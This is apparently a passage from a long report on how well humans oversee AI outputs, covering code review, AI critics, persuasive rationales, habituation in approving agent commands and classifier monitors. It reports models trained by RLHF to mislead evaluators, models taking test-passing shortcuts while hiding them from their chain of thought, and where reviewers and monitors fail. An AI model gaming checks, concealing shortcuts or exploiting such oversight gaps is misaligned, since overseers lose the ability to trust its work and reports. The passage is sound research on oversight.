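### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are the usual quick check on code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared test results with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, its code passed all the tests that the projects' own developers had written. The researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready for the project to use.

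Four of those 15 had passed every test. One of the four got the core function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of the four. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours, so even code that was unacceptable as written might save much of the work. This is a rough estimate from very few programs, and both projects have unusually high standards.

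METR (2026) then ran a larger study with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems with automated tests.

Even maintainers who know a project well can be inconsistent. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted 68% of these. After adjusting for that, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

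Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Human review of code can therefore find faults that tests miss. In the mid-Atlantic bail court, by contrast, most judges would have done better to follow the algorithm.

But the result for human-written code suggests that the maintainers sometimes reject good work. If all 47 of those changes were good, they wrongly rejected 32% of them. The true rate may be lower, because a project's standards can change and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They also rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections may have been over minor problems.

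The study cannot give a catch rate, because it used the maintainers' own decisions as the standard of quality. Its exact figures are also out of date, since the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model had only one attempt and could not respond to feedback. Newer models may write much better code, but a test still covers only what its author thought to test.

### Research that runs but does not convince

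Research conclusions are harder to verify than code, even when the research consists largely of code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with data tables receives unexpected data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

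They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, and had supplied code to reproduce their results. A reviewer who only reran that code would have found few problems.

The agents' main mistakes were in how they chose evidence and what they concluded from it. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The expert reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". In the other project, the reviewer, David Africa, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it tested.

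Such careful review takes a lot of time. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days. Ordinary peer review is quicker but less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees independently judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

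The study covered only two questions. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same faults, so the result is less likely to be due to one badly configured system. But neither agent produced a good paper, so the study cannot show how often these reviewers would reject good work by an AI.

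### AI help with the checking

If a person can't check every part of a long output, another AI model can go through it first. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that criticisms written by a model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

In 2024 OpenAI trained models to criticise code, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises the results. These critics caught more bugs than unaided people, and on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but a person and a critic working together did so less often than the critic alone. This was an early reason to think a person and a critic might review better together than either would alone.

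Later studies have mostly tested AI reviewers by planting errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Similarly, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of the errors and all the models combined caught 83.3%. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), however, the combined reviews from different models caught only 56.7% of the errors planted in code and analysis.

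Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they always miss the same ones. Combining reviewers also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

All seven errors that every system in Litvak's study missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. AI reviewers may be generally weak at noticing missing content. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a particular project. Missing content was the subject of 24.6% of human comments but only 5.4% of AI comments, while AI reviewers commented much more on formatting. When three AI reviewers examined the same changes as people had, the best raised only 3.9% of the people's 1,912 concerns. The scoring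 was strict, and an AI comment could be useful without matching a human one, so this figure doesn't measure how useful the AI reviews were overall.

AI reviewers also struggle with errors that only someone who knows the subject would recognise. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. Claude found all five when they were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Five functions is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a high score on familiar bugs doesn't reliably predict performance on unfamiliar ones.

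A good AI reviewer may still fail to improve a person's decision. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention: they found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Something similar happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same serious objections as the human experts but mixed them with numerous small ones. The agents treated all the objections as about equally important, and they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research.

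A shared AI review could also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who did not have that critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the narrower spread could easily be chance. But if the effect is real, a court or company that gave several reviewers the same AI summary would lose some of the benefit of having several.

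Other forms of help have done better. *ExCritique* (2026) tested an interactive display for inspecting large numbers of AI-written explanations, and people found more faulty ones with it than with a simpler tool. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways to help people check an AI's answers against a document. AI-written explanations and relevant passages from the document both saved time, but the explanations led people to miss more wrong answers. The passages were a good compromise for simple questions, though people may do better with the whole document when questions are complex.

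The reviewer can use the passages to check the answer, but the explanation itself also needs checking. The planted-error studies measure whether an AI can find faults, so they do not show whether it helps people reject the outputs they should reject.

### Whether the reviewer needs to know more than the system

People increasingly review systems that are better than they are at the task. This gap in skill matters least when the output is easy to verify. Someone who could never have found a proof can run a proof checker on it, and someone who cannot program can tell that a login fix failed if customers still can't log in.

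A reviewer's knowledge matters more when there is no such test, but it may differ from the knowledge needed to do the work. METR's maintainers did not have to program better than the models to see that a change did not follow their project's conventions. Nguyen and Africa knew what would count as an answer to their own research questions. A reviewer with general technical skill but no knowledge of the project or question might have missed the same faults.

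A person who is less accurate than a system may still improve on its answers. *CANDY* (2025) tested people who checked Chinese news claims with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On claims from before the model's training data ended, the model alone was right 78% of the time, while people who used it scored between 79.3% and 85.0%, depending on their education. On later claims, which its training data didn't cover, the model scored 71% and people who used it scored between 74.3% and 82.7%. Every group was more accurate than the model alone, and the gains were larger on the later claims. The claims were short, so the study provides little evidence about whether the same people could judge a 50-page report.

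An organisation could also ask people to review only the outputs about which the model is least confident. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that human raters were more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the statements about which the AI was least confident. Selecting outputs this way works only if the model's confidence reliably predicts its errors, and Kirgis and colleagues report that current frontier models are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded at a task.

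Expertise does not guarantee good review, since the developers who did not find a larger number of serious bugs with AI help were experts. Expertise is also less useful if the reviewer has no time to apply it. The experts who judged the agents' research had days to review two papers, and few companies could give reviewers that much time for every report an agent writes.

Models are currently strongest where their work is easiest to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked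 models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Part of the reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is easier to use when a computer can check the answer. The same checks can help a reviewer who is less skilled than the model. On work that calls for judgement, the reviewer has no such check but may still have better judgement than the model. If models overtake people at that work too, reviewers will have to assess outputs they can't check automatically, from a model with better judgement than their own.

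## Fluent rationales and the reviewer's judgement

A reviewer who cannot test an output must rely mostly on the reasons the system gives for it. Risk scores come with few reasons or none, and the Kentucky judges heard one word over the telephone. A frontier model can write a page of argument about the case, and more if the reviewer objects. This text may help the reviewer see that the output is wrong, or it may remove a justified doubt.

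### Lists of factors and written arguments

The explanation of a simple score is its calculation. In the Kentucky example, a defendant with 13 points got 7 of them for a new charge while another case was pending. A judge who saw the list of points and knew that the court had already dismissed the other case could subtract the 7 and find that the defendant was still in the moderate band. The list contains no argument, and every item on it affected the score.

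Many lenders now use formulas too complicated to explain this way, so they run a second program that estimates how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. But *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of explanations in credit scoring, points out that neither loan officers nor applicants read such lists of numbers. Researchers have therefore started using language models to turn the numbers into prose.

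In a criminal justice example from *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), a study of the tone of AI explanations, participants saw a defendant's profile, a risk score of 7 and a short paragraph of reasons. The paragraph cited eight earlier offences and a felony charge, noted that the lack of juvenile offences lowered the score slightly, and concluded that the defendant was very likely to reoffend within two years. Unlike the score alone, the paragraph reads as if someone had weighed the case.

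Participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining why a system had judged an online review to be fake. They preferred model-written text to highlighted words on all six measures, including satisfaction and ease of understanding. These preferences don't show that the text made them better at spotting the system's mistakes.

A frontier model can also respond to the reviewer's questions. A developer can ask an agent why a login fix changes the password database and get an answer. This could improve review. The worse bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were reluctant to release people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted misconduct poorly, and a rationale that addressed this might have changed some of their decisions. But a model can also answer a reviewer's objections when its output is wrong.

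### When being convinced is evidence

A convincing rationale is evidence for an answer only if rationales convince the reviewer more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are right, and the rationale convinces the reviewer in 95% of those cases. Let *b* be the share of wrong answers whose rationale also convinces the reviewer. After being convinced, the reviewer should put the chance that the answer is right at

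(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × *b*)

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and a reviewer who approves an answer whenever its rationale is convincing.

| | *b* = 90% | *b* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a convincing rationale | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong answers with a convincing rationale | 90 | 30 |
| Chance that an answer is right if its rationale convinces | 90.5% | 96.6% |
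| Chance that an answer is right if its rationale does not convince | 81.8% | 39.1% |
| Catch rate | 10% | 70% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 5% |

If *b* is 90%, a convincing rationale should raise the reviewer's confidence only from 90% to 90.5%. An unconvincing one isn't much use either, because more than four in five of the answers the reviewer rejects are right. If *b* is 30%, the rationales are useful mainly because they fail to convince the reviewer of most wrong answers.

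A reviewer feels equally convinced in both cases and can't tell from the text which one applies. Finding out requires seeded errors or later outcomes that show which answers were wrong. If *b* were higher than 95%, a convincing rationale should lower the reviewer's confidence below 90%.

### Early experiments on explanations

Research on explanations began with predictive models that labelled things or picked an answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In one of them, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy on their own and 74.6% when given an AI's advice with explanations, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise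 when the AI is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and an argument of at most two sentences for the logic questions. The researchers based the arguments for right answers on a preparation book and wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same style. They tried to make both sound reasonable, so this part of the experiment is close to the *b* = 90% case.

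The confidence figure helped even without an explanation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation made no real difference (88%). Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

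On the book reviews, explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes there, and so learned to rely on it less. They also tried showing an argument for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases but were not significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

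*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It starts from the observation that tasks vary greatly in the effort they take, and explanations in how easy they are to check. A person has more reason to use an explanation if checking it is easier than doing the task. If an agent says that the code crashes at line 212 whenever a customer's basket is empty, the developer can test that in a minute, but a claim that a new design will be easier to maintain gives the developer nothing to test.

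The findings still conflict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites both studies as evidence on opposite sides, and notes that some types of explanation may increase overreliance while others help people use AI more efficiently.

### Explanations written by language models

Later experiments used text written by language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

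The standard explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the AUC, the measure researchers applied to the pretrial risk tools, participants' confidence ratings scored only 0.59–0.60, barely better than guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75–0.78, so those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

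The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34 words. The shortest gave no reasons, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer, whether it was right or wrong. But people who read the long ones were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54) than people who saw no reasons (AUC 0.57).

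Expressing uncertainty did help when it was accurate. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that wrote "I am sure" only when its internal confidence was high, and "I am not sure" when it was low. People's ratings then distinguished right from wrong answers better. The phrase gives the reader much the same information as the percentage in Bansal and colleagues' study, so in both experiments a simple statement of confidence was at least as useful as the model's reasons. Such a statement would be less useful for long tasks, where frontier models are still poor at judging whether they have succeeded.

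In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so their overrides made the results slightly worse. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also made results worse when they overrode. The cause may be different, since few of the participants knew the subjects they were asked about, while the judges were professionals.

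Explanations can also discourage further checking. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that varied whether a model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also raised people's confidence in their own final answers and made people less likely to ask the model follow-up questions. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

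Warnings have had mixed success. The same summary describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images with a model's help. The researchers tried adding a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words the model was uncertain about, and giving advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on it.

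### The same decision with and without an argument

A direct test of whether the findings on risk scores transfer to frontier AI would keep the decision the same and change only the advice. Researchers could use past bail cases in which the judge released the defendant, so that the outcome is known. One group of judges would see only a risk score, and another would see the same score with a model-written argument for it. If the researchers deliberately made some scores wrong, they could compare how often each group caught the wrong scores and how often it rejected correct ones.

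Several experiments share part of this design. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* gave participants risk scores and written reasons, but tested the effect of tone. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used a loan decision. Participants read 11 facts about an applicant, judged whether the applicant was creditworthy, and could then question an AI system's prediction by choosing from a list of queries. Many of the replies were charts with short descriptions, which show how the credit model behaves but do not argue that its prediction about this applicant is right.

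In the experiments on logic questions and on academic subjects, adding an argument to the AI's answer increased people's trust without making them better at recognising the AI's errors. This suggests that a written rationale would also increase deference to a risk score, but neither experiment involved a decision about a person. Judges might resist a fluent argument if they have strong views about bail, or they might welcome it because it gives them reasons to quote if a release goes wrong.

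More deference would not always make the decisions worse. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow their algorithm, so an argument that persuaded them to approve all its recommendations might have reduced misconduct. Their catch rate would then have been zero, and their review would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### Training that rewards approval

So far *b*, the share of wrong answers with a convincing rationale, has been a fixed number, but training can raise it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that would get high ratings. If the raters can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, a model may get higher ratings by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

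Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small language models, one that wrote programs and one that answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one using people's judgements of arguments and the other using people's general preferences between chatbot replies.

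The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This resembled what people did in a pilot study, where they tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The researchers then hired 35 people with experience reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. They checked outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, could run the programs, and earned more if they judged correctly. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

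| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Change in catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | From 59.0% to 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | From 53.3% to 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | From 70.4% to 52.1% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. On the programming task, overall approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4, so almost all of the extra approvals went to wrong programs.

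The result for the model trained on judgements of arguments may be even worse than it looks in the table. The evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, although each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. By a rough calculation from these figures, people approved the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones, unless it was wrong on nearly four in five questions. If so, their approval of an answer was a reason to doubt it. The calculation is rough because the approval figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

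The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training as before, but the model's outputs had changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The model's arguments for wrong answers had often contradicted themselves before training, for example by first defending answer A and then ending with a defence of B, and they became more consistent afterwards. In an argument about academic publishing, the trained model invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

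After training, the programs were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. A wrong program had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training it could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training.

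The effect of training depends on what it rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Developers of frontier models can do the same only for work that a computer can check. If they train on people's approval for other work, rationales may become convincing fastest where reviewers most need them to be informative.

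The study has limits as evidence about current systems. Its models were tiny by today's standards. The passages ran to several thousand words, too long to read properly in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument more than a careful reviewer would, though many real reviewers are also short of time. The evaluators also had to judge the output as it stood, without questioning the model.

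### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A rationale can be persuasive and lead to the right answer without describing how the system reached it. This doesn't matter for a proof, which is valid or not however the model found it, or for a repair to a program, which a developer can judge by what it does. But it matters a great deal when a lender turns someone down for a loan. In most countries that person has a right to know why, and a plausible reason that played no part in the decision could hide discrimination.

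The problem is easy to show in credit scoring, because researchers can compare a written explanation with the formula behind the score. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) asked language models to rank the factors behind a credit model's predictions. Without the credit model's own figures, they produced rankings that only partly matched those figures. They drew on general knowledge about lending, so they could name factors that sounded sensible but had little influence on the score. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns that fluency can make an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the correct one.

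Here the language model was describing another system. Many frontier models also write out their own reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reviewer might expect this to be a more reliable account of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested these accounts and found that they do not always reflect the model's reasoning. More than a year later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still described the science of AI reasoning as "far from settled".

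Training can make a chain of thought less informative, as Google found by accident. Models sometimes learn to earn reward through shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without doing the job. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly affecting the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

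During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

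In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which helps identify the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the result fits what Wen and colleagues found. In both cases, training changed what the text revealed more than it improved the work, and neither result requires a model that sets out to deceive its reviewers.

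### What a reviewer can do with a written reason

Even after that training run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning. A bare score would have revealed none of them. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that reading a model's chain of thought can expose shortcuts far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The reader in that study was GPT-4o, a weaker AI model than the one it monitored. A reviewer may therefore not need to be as capable as a system to find faults in its reasoning, provided that the faults appear there.

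Written reasons can also help people directly. If an officer has counted the same conviction twice, a judge could notice it in a written explanation, but not if the judge hears only "moderate". Contradictions in a model's explanation can be a sign to the reader that the answer is wrong. The experts who rejected the AI agents' research papers could object to a faulty inference only because it was written down.

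Reviewers can also question a frontier model, which they can't do with a risk score. This is an advantage, but they may not use it, since explanations made participants less likely to ask follow-up questions. The calculation above also applies to the model's replies. A satisfying reply is evidence that the model is right only if the model gives such replies more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

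Suppose a reviewer asks for one explanation and then raises four objections, and the model responds convincingly each time. If each response has a 95% chance of being convincing when the model's answer is right and a 90% chance when it is wrong, and the responses are independent, five convincing responses should raise the reviewer's confidence in the answer from 90% to only about 92%. If the chance when the answer is wrong were 30% instead, two convincing responses should raise it to almost 99%. Real responses are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has defended a mistake well once can probably do so again, so a long discussion would often raise confidence by less than these figures.

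Reviewers can learn more from their questions by asking the model for something they can check. A developer can ask which input makes the program fail, then try that input. A loan officer can ask which entry in the applicant's file supports a claim about missed payments, then open the file. Both can then catch a reply that is fluent but wrong, because they are comparing it with something the model did not write.

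## The number of approvals and the reviewer's attention

A developer who gets 200 permission prompts a day and spends two minutes on each needs 6.7 hours, most of a working day. At five seconds each, the same prompts take 17 minutes. In five seconds, the developer can recognise a familiar command but can't open the script it runs.

Suppose the developer has one hour a day for careful checks, enough to cover 30 of the 200 prompts, or 15%. If a careful check catches 80% of dangerous commands, a glance catches none, and the developer picks the 30 prompts at random, the overall catch rate is 12%. Even if careful checks caught every dangerous command, the rate would be only 15%.

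There is little evidence that workload explains poor review of risk scores. Spanish police, for example, nearly always kept VioGén's risk band, even though officers who interview each woman can't handle hundreds of cases a day. People who use AI agents may face far more decisions than those officers, so volume could matter more for them.

### Mass sign-off at an insurance company

Human reviewers faced extreme volumes of approvals before frontier AI. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, built a system called PXDX that checks whether the tests and procedures on a claim are ones the company accepts for the diagnosis. If they aren't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

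That comes to about 100 hours of work. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing those for two minutes each would have kept about twelve people busy full time.

Cigna had chosen to work this way. Alan Muney, whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. The company says it is "incorrect" that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them, and says it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

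Most mistakes would never have been discovered, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, appealed after Cigna called his $350 vitamin D test medically unnecessary. Cigna rejected the appeal, but an independent reviewer found the test was justified, and the company eventually paid.

An employer who gave one person thousands of agent actions a day to approve would create the same conditions.

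### Habituation and rare targets

People respond less to something as they encounter it more often, which psychologists call habituation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so repeated approvals are poor evidence of trust.

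Even alert reviewers tend to miss rare things. Psychologists have studied this mostly with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change.

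Suppose that when half of all items are bad, a reviewer misses 7% of the bad items and wrongly rejects 7% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer's miss rate then rises to 30% and their ability to tell the two apart stays the same, the standard signal detection model implies that they wrongly reject only about 0.8% of harmless items. The table applies these rates to 10,000 items, of which 100 are bad.

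| Reviewer | Bad items missed | Good items rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ready to object as when half the items are bad | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Has adjusted to rare targets | 30 | 75 | 105 |

The adjustment removes 85% of the errors, so it is sensible if both kinds of error are equally bad. In this example it does harm only if a miss is more than about 27 times as bad as a false rejection. Missing a command that wipes a company's database is easily that bad.

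Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers, so experience may not protect developers either. They also found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Bail judges get too little feedback, but a developer who watches one approved command after another run without trouble gets frequent feedback, nearly all of it in favour of approving.

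These experiments used images rather than commands, and most set the share of targets at 2–5%. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer than that. Small studies also tended to report larger effects than big ones, so the published results may exaggerate the size of the effect.

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people catch dangerous commands among routine ones. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed.

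The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that checks actions in place of a person, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
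| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

People also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, catching only 5.2% of the 116 it allowed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands may have appeared harmless, so both people and the classifier missed them.

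Even the extra 0.6 percentage points may be an overestimate, because the testers did not know that a classifier was screening the commands, and people who knew might check less. A good classifier also makes dangerous commands rarer among those the person reviews. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier stops 89% of the dangerous ones, only about one in 9,000 of the commands that reach the person is dangerous.

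The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so part of the fall may reflect which testers got that far.

Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure. Testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in the session. If they had kept catching commands at their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%.

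People catch a far larger share of threats when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. But players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build files. These results are roughly what we would expect from the research on rare targets, although the game differed from Anthropic's study in many other ways.

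The command that players of the game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. The name sounds routine, but the log above the prompt showed that the command sent data to an outside server.

### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a command that deletes everything in a disposable test environment does little damage, so some may have had no reason to care. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people who care about a search are less affected by how rare the targets are. Developers protecting their own company's data might therefore catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

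Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 13.6% of those too, the same share as of dangerous commands, they showed no ability to tell the two apart. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at about that rate, they could recognise danger to some degree.

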